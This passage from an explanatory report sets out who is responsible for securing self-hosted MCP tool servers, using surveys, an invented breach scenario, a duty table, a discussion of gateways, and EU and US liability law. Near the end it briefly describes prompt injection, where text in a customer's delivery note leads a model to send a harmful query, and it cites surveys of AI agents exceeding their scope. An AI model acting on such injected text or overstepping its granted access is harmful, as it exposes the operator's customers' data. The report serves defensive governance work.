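These percentages are unreliable because the paper's tables are inconsistent. ToolHive covers all six registry attacks in the summary table but none in the detailed attack-by-attack table. MCP-Gateway covers half of the four transport attacks in the summary table but three in the detailed one. According to the paper's text, no other product covers any transport attack, yet the summary table lists 25% coverage for two others. The abstract describes the supply chain as a persistent gap, while the results section places it among the best-protected layers.

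The finding about the transport layer is better supported. In the detailed table, only MCP-Gateway addresses DNS rebinding or message interception, and no product addresses false messages between agents.

The coverage figures would not measure protection even if they were consistent. Rostamzadeh and colleagues counted a product as covering an attack if its design put it in a position to detect, block or limit that attack. They didn't run the attacks, so 50% coverage doesn't mean a product stops half of them. The study also leaves out ordinary controls such as TLS, which protects against interception, and `Host` header checks, which stop DNS rebinding. An operator without any of the 13 products may therefore still have a well-protected network.

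The scheme has no layer for the operating system, so kernel patches, user accounts and containers have no clear place in it. This leads to odd assignments for a self-hosted server. For example, one of the 49 attacks exploits a local server that listens on `0.0.0.0`, and the study lists the host application as the attack's primary layer. At the example company, only the network administrator, not the programmers of the staff assistant, can close a port on another machine, so the company has to assign this duty to whoever controls the setting.

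### What surveys show about ownership

Surveys suggest that many companies haven't settled these assignments, although the evidence is weaker than headlines imply. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on an online survey by the Cloud Security Alliance in January 2026, with 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Asked who is mainly responsible for deciding how AI agents log in and access systems, 28% named security teams, 21% development or engineering, 19% IT and 9% identity teams. Another 9% reported no clear owner.

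Baron concludes that no single team owns agents' access. That is true across companies, but a company where the developers decide everything does have an owner. Only the 9% without an owner are direct evidence of a gap. The ranking of the teams is also uncertain, because a seven-point difference could be due to chance in a sample this small.

Respondents were less certain about who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. Of those surveyed, 28% named security or IT teams, 25% developers, and 18% business or product owners, while 15% were unsure. A company can therefore have someone who grants agents access and still not know who is responsible for what they do.

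Another headline result is less alarming than it sounds. The Cloud Security Alliance's announcement, *Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026), and the report's own summary both give a figure of 68%. In the detailed findings, 32% could distinguish agent actions from human ones "very clearly", so the 68% may include people who can do so fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to whoever or whatever started them.

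The security company HiddenLayer (2026) reports that 73% of organisations have internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. A year earlier, it found that 76% were debating which teams should control AI security. The two questions differ, so the small drop doesn't show progress. Teams can also argue about a duty that already has an owner.

The evidence about inventories and retirement is more direct. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) describes a survey with 418 responses, also from January 2026. In the past year, 82% had discovered unknown agents, although 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. The 82% doesn't show how many agents remain hidden, because finding them is partly a sign of good searching. Only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents. Digital IT News' *The State of Non-Human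 Identity and AI Security Report Released* reports that in another Alliance survey, 78% had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities.

Companies that sell related security products paid for all of the Alliance's surveys, and the sponsors of the two January surveys helped write the questions. Results can also vary widely between surveys. In April, the Alliance reported that 65% of 418 respondents had experienced an incident involving an agent in the past year. Five days earlier, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), based on a survey for another sponsor, had put the figure at 47%. All of these surveys ask about AI agents or AI security in general, so they are only indirect evidence about tool servers.

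### One incident, step by step

Suppose a developer at the example company wants to try a new version of the order database server. The incident below is invented, but it combines weaknesses that real servers have had.

| What happens | Who could have stopped it | Who could have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer starts a test copy with no login and publishes its port on every address | The developer, by publishing it on loopback | A colleague who reviews the start command |
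| 2. A broad rule from an old test is still in the cloud firewall, so the port is open to the internet | The network administrator, by deleting the rule | Whoever scans the company's addresses from outside |
| 3. The database team gives the test copy the web shop's account, which can change every table | The database administrator, by creating a limited account | The same administrator, from the account's new connections |
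| 4. The developer moves to another project and leaves the copy running | The developer, by retiring it | Whoever compares running servers with the inventory |
| 5. A stranger finds the port and reads customers' names and addresses through `execute_sql` | The programmers, by requiring a login | Whoever reads the tool server's log |
| 6. The stranger changes the delivery address on 200 orders | The database administrator, through the limited account in step 3 | The database team, if it notices where the connection comes from |
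| 7. Customers complain two days later, and the company spends another day looking for the cause | The security lead, with joined logs and a practised plan | Customer support, from the pattern of complaints |

Nobody made an unusual mistake, and almost any of these people could have prevented the loss alone. The limited account, `orders_reader`, would have prevented the most harm. With it, the stranger could have read order numbers, regions and dates, but couldn't have read customers' details or changed anything.

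Steps 5 and 6 went unnoticed because each log looked harmless by itself. The tool server's log recorded calls from an unknown address, but nobody reads the log of a test copy. The database log recorded address changes by the web shop's account, which makes such changes all day. Anyone comparing the two logs would have seen within minutes that these changes came from a tool server that was supposed to be idle.

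The shared account also made the response harder. Once the database team suspected the account, they could not disable it without closing the web shop. Stopping the test copy would have cut off the stranger, but somebody first had to know it existed. In Baron's survey, 43% of organisations use shared accounts for agents.

### A duty table for the example company

A duty table helps only if it has a name in every cell. Two rows are especially likely to look like this:

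| Duty | Who acts | Who is answerable | Evidence | Who covers a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join logs across layers | Each team keeps its own log | | | |
| Retire servers and accounts | The developer, if anyone | | | |

The logging row stays blank because three teams have to do the work, and the benefit appears only during an investigation. Retiring a server could take only one person an hour, but that person gains nothing from it and may break something that still depends on the server.

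In the completed table, the person who acts does the work, and the answerable person makes sure it gets done. The last column names someone with a separate control that limits the harm if the duty fails, much like the fallback layer in the study by Rostamzadeh and colleagues.

| Duty | Who acts | Who is answerable | Evidence | Who covers a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the host and reboot it | Platform engineer | Head of IT | The running kernel's version | Network administrator, by limiting who can connect |
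| Rebuild the image and update packages | Programmer named for the image | Programming lead | The running image's date and its lock file | Platform engineer, with a sandbox |
| Set ports and firewall rules | Network administrator | Head of IT | Scans from inside and outside after each change | Programming lead, with a login on every server |
| Check logins and permissions | Programmers | Programming lead | Rejected test requests after each upgrade | Network administrator, by admitting only the assistant's machine |
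| Check tool inputs | Programmers | Programming lead | A test for every input of every tool | Database administrator, with a limited account |
| Limit the database account | Database administrator | Head of IT | Refused `UPDATE` and `DELETE` commands | Platform engineer, with a tested backup |
| Preserve users' identities in adapters | Programmers | Programming lead | Different results for northern and southern clerks | Database administrator, with row-level rules |
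| Keep the inventory | Security lead | Head of IT | A monthly comparison with scans and running containers | Network administrator, by blocking unregistered servers |
| Approve new tools | Security lead and head of sales | Head of IT | A signed record of the version, tools and account | Programming lead, with a list of permitted tools in the assistant |
| Join logs across layers | Platform engineer | Security lead | One test question traced from the assistant to the database each month | Database administrator, with a separate query log |
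| Respond to incidents | Security lead | Head of IT | Notes and timings from a drill every six months | Platform engineer, with authority to stop any tool server |
| Retire servers and accounts | The server's named owner | Security lead | A closed port and a failed login with the old account | Database administrator, with an expiry date on every test password |

Each row lists evidence that another person can check, such as a scan from outside rather than a statement that "the firewall is configured correctly". The expiry date in the last row is an easy safeguard against forgetting. In PostgreSQL, `VALID UNTIL` sets the date after which the server refuses new logins with that password.

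The table assigns duties only to the company's own staff, although a cloud provider or an upstream maintainer does some of the work. The company can't make an open-source developer publish a fix, so the table covers what its staff do when a fix is released and when one isn't.

A database backup can restore changed addresses but can't undo a leak of customers' details. In a small company, one person may hold several of these roles. If the same person is assigned to carry out a duty and to cover for its failure, that row has no real backup when they are ill or on holiday. The company could pay an outside firm to take on some of those duties, or rely more on controls that work without anyone's attention, such as expiry dates and firewall rules that block by default.

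### Whether a gateway should do the work

A gateway in front of all the tool servers can perform parts of several duties. It can log every call in one format, keep the list of permitted tools and cut off a server within seconds. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends gateways or proxies because each component then doesn't need its own logging code. In the study by Rostamzadeh and colleagues, MCP-Gateway had the highest coverage for both the host and transport layers, but that judgement is based on its design.

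The NSA is more cautious. In its May 2026 guide, it describes security proxies that can interpret MCP traffic as limited and still maturing, and advises care with sensitive data. Some products may have improved since then.

A gateway also increases the damage a single break-in can do. An intruder there could use its stored credentials to call every tool, then change the rules and delete the records of these actions. Within a few months in 2026, operators of LiteLLM faced both a malicious release and attacks on a flaw in the program.

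A gateway outage cuts off every tool, even if the tool servers are working. The operator has to decide beforehand whether clients may connect directly to the tool servers during an outage. For the order database, they shouldn't, because a direct connection would skip the gateway's checks and logs, and staff can wait an hour for an answer about late orders.

A gateway wouldn't have prevented the incident with the test copy, because the stranger connected straight to the open port. A gateway controls only the traffic that passes through it, so each tool server must refuse connections that don't come from the gateway. It also doesn't cover local stdio servers on developers' laptops unless somebody configures the clients to use it.

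An operator that uses a gateway can reduce these risks in several ways:

- Give the gateway a separate, narrow credential for each server, or exchange tokens so that calls keep the user's identity.
- Keep the login and permission checks on the tool servers, so that the gateway isn't the only barrier.
- Send its logs to a system that the gateway's administrators can't alter.
- Add the gateway to the duty table, with its own owner, patches and incident drill.

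The example company has only two tool servers, for orders and parcels. A reverse proxy and joined logs would give it most of the benefit of a gateway without storing every credential in one place. A gateway becomes worthwhile when the company has too many servers for its staff to keep logins, tool lists and logs consistent by hand.

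## Legal accountability when a self-hosted server fails

The duty table sets out who answers to whom within the example company. It does not bind a regulator, or a customer whose address leaks, because neither agreed to it. A cloud provider's responsibility table has the same limit. When it is part of a contract, it can determine whether the provider or the company bears a loss, but the customer can still make a claim against the company.

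An open-source licence works in much the same way. Suppose the developer of the order database server published it under the MIT licence, a common one that supplies software "as is" and excludes the author's liability. The company accepted those terms when it took the code, so it would struggle to recover its losses from the developer. The licence doesn't reduce what the company owes its customers, because they never agreed to it.

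Four EU laws matter most here. The first two in the table apply to organisations that handle data or run certain services, and the other two to those that supply software.

| Law | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that use personal data, and those that handle it for them | Applies since 2018 |
| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | Applies through national laws, which were due in October 2024 |
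| Cyber Resilience Act | Commercial suppliers of software and connected hardware | Reporting duties apply since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, and in some cases importers and sellers | Covers products supplied or first used from 9 December 2026 |

### Duties of the organisation that runs the server

Under the GDPR, a company is the "controller" of personal data if it decides why and how to use the data. The example company is the controller of its customers' names and addresses, even if someone else wrote the software that reads them. Article 32 requires security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. It mentions encryption, the ability to restore data and regular testing, but no particular products or settings.

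In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a leak doesn't by itself prove that the security measures were inadequate. The case was about hackers who took data from Bulgaria's tax agency. But the court also held that the controller has to prove its measures were appropriate, and that a person's fear that their data will be misused can count as damage. The evidence column in the duty table is therefore useful in court, where last month's external scan and a refused `UPDATE` command would help the company far more than a manager's assurance that the firewall was in order.

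Article 32 also binds processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. The cloud provider and the AI company whose model reads the query results are usually processors. The outside developer wrote the code but never handles the orders, so it has no security duties under the GDPR. Fines for inadequate security can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A controller must report a personal data breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, a page from the security company Bright Defense,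 reports that the proposal was still awaiting a committee decision after amendments in late July 2026. Companies should plan for 72 hours until a new rule takes effect.

NIS2 goes further for the organisations it covers, which must manage security risks, including those from their direct suppliers, and handle flaws in the systems they acquire and maintain. After a significant incident, they must submit an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Their management must approve the security measures and can be liable for failures. Selling its own goods online doesn't by itself bring a shop under NIS2, but running an online marketplace for other traders can. The example company should check whether its country's version of the law covers its other activities.

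### Duties of software suppliers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers software that can connect to a device or network. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. From December 2027, manufacturers must supply products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. They must also list the main components in an SBOM and normally provide free security updates for at least five years. A program that gives every visitor administrator rights by default, as Langflow did, would be hard to reconcile with the rule on default settings.

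Products already on the market before that date escape these duties unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The reporting duties, however, cover older products too. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the portal that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened for these reports. A manufacturer that learns of attacks on a flaw in its product must send:

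- an early warning within 24 hours;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

The reporting period starts once the manufacturer is reasonably certain that someone is exploiting the flaw, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Fines under the act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, what they can do about it. This requirement is the most useful one for operators, who would otherwise have to find the advisory themselves.

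The act applies only to software supplied in the course of a commercial activity. An unpaid developer who publishes a database server on GitHub has no duties under it, and neither does someone who only contributes code to another person's open-source project. But a developer who charges for the software, or sells support for more than it costs to provide, may be acting commercially.

Lighter rules apply to open-source software stewards, which are organisations, such as some foundations, that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. They must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they don't have to meet the manufacturer's product requirements and can't be fined under the act. A steward must be a legal entity, so a lone developer can't qualify. The Agentic AI Foundation may qualify as a steward of MCP.

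Stewards must report from 11 December 2027, a date also given in Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Manufacturers start earlier because the early start covers the article on their reports, while the stewards' duty is in a different article that applies only from the later date. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists stewards beside manufacturers, which might wrongly suggest that both already have to report.

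### Compensation for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product, including software, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Older rules govern products supplied before 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to pass their national laws.

Several of its rules favour the injured person:

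- A contract can't exclude or limit the manufacturer's liability to that person.
- The manufacturer remains fully liable even if a third party, such as an intruder, contributed to the harm.
- A missing security update can make the manufacturer liable if supplying it was within the manufacturer's control.
- A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this.

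But the directive covers few of the losses that a tool server is likely to cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't purely for professional use, or the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. It doesn't cover a leak of names and addresses, so the affected customers would normally claim under the GDPR, which allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss.

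The EU Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. A company that builds a free component into its commercial product is also liable for defects in that component.

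### Internal use, paid access and modified copies

The example company uses its server internally. Its legal position would change if it charged other firms for access or sold them modified copies to run themselves.

| Law | Internal use | Paid access | Modified copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Controller of its customers' data | Usually a processor for client firms | No new role if it never handles the buyers' data |
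| NIS2 | Depends on its size and sector | Likely to apply if it offers a cloud service and is at least medium-sized | Depends on its other business |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No manufacturer's duties | None for remote access alone | Manufacturer's duties |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer of tools it wrote for its own use | Manufacturer of the online service | Manufacturer |

The two supplier laws treat internal software differently. Mondaq's *Does The EU Cyber Resilience Act Apply To Your Product?* explains that software a company develops only for its own use falls outside the act. The Product Liability Directive counts people who make a product for their own use as manufacturers. This matters little for the order tools, because the directive doesn't cover leaks, but it could matter for a tool that controls machinery and injures somebody.

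The Cyber Resilience Act and the product liability directive also differ on paid access. Software that runs remotely isn't a product under the act merely because people can use it, according to the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, as reported in Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Guidance Now Out* (2026). The act applies if the company also supplies an app that can't perform one of its functions without the server, because the server then counts as part of the app. The product liability directive treats software as a product even when customers only use it online, according to recital 13 in the copy published by Lexaris.

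A company that sells modified copies of a server under its own name is a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. It is also a manufacturer if it sells them without its name but has modified the server substantially. A patch that only fixes a flaw isn't a substantial modification, but a new feature can be. The act gives the example of a new input that the software has to validate, so adding an `execute_sql` tool to somebody else's server could be enough. The company's duties as a manufacturer then cover the changed part, or the whole product if the change affects its overall security.

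### The position in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 32. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, which can include poor cybersecurity, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2015 in a case against the hotel company Wyndham. States add their own laws on security and breach notices.

The FTC's case against the credit bureau Equifax is the closest well-known parallel to an unpatched tool server. In March 2017, Equifax learned of a critical flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source program behind one of its websites. According to the FTC, Equifax's security team ordered staff to install the patch within 48 hours, but nobody checked that they had. Attackers got in through the flaw, found administrator passwords in an unprotected file, and took data on about 147 million people. In 2019, Equifax agreed to pay at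 least $575 million to settle with federal agencies and the states.

Equifax paid a settlement for failing to install an available patch for a flaw in open-source software. This case shows that an open-source licence does little to protect an operator, though the settlement sets no binding rule about how fast a company must patch.

Individuals can also sue for negligence. They generally have to show that the company owed them reasonable care, failed to provide it and harmed them as a result. State courts disagree about when such a duty exists, and federal courts require a concrete injury, so a leak with no known misuse may not be enough. In disputes between businesses, the contract often matters more than negligence law. A supplier may limit its liability to a year's fees, which leaves the operator with most of a large loss.

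### The example company after a leak

In the incident with the forgotten test copy, a stranger read customers' names and addresses and redirected 200 orders. If the company is in the EU, it has to report this to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. Regulators generally take "aware" to mean reasonably certain that somebody compromised personal data. The company first heard complaints two days after the intrusion and found the cause a day later. Several complaints about changed addresses might already meet that test, so the company would be safer counting from the first complaint it confirmed. If the risk to customers is high, it must tell them as well.

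The company would have trouble defending its security under Article 32 because the missing login, the open port and the unrestricted database account were all cheap to fix. The cloud provider could point out that the company controlled the firewall rule, and the outside developer that the company had started the copy without a login. Neither appears to have broken any duty of its own.

The case would be harder to decide if the stranger had used a newly published flaw during the nine days before the company installed the fix. The company could argue that it responded appropriately if it had blocked the faulty function as soon as the advisory came out, but that argument would be much harder to make if it had done nothing until the new image was running.

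In the United States, the company might not have to notify customers of the leak. Most state notification laws apply only when a name leaks together with something more sensitive, such as a Social Security number or bank details. The FTC could still act if the company had promised customers better security than it provided.

### Questions that remain untested

No reported judgment appears to deal with an MCP server yet, and the rules for suppliers are too new to have been worked out in detail. The European Commission describes its guidance as non-binding in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy complains that NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act may impose overlapping duties on companies that sell access to a server along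 with an app.

Liability for prompt injection is especially hard to assign. If text in a customer's delivery note makes the model send a harmful query, the weakness could lie in the model, the staff assistant or the tool that accepted the query. Each supplier could blame another, and courts have little guidance on how much resistance to such text a buyer is entitled to expect.

The dispute over stdio commands raises a similar question about secure defaults. OX Security would presumably argue that an SDK which runs any command isn't secure by default. But if the SDK is free software under a steward, the manufacturer's rule on defaults doesn't apply to it. The rule does apply to a company that sells a product built on the SDK, and that company must also make sure that free components don't weaken the product's security. On this reading, the product's developer would have the legal duty to check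 commands, which matches the MCP project's position.
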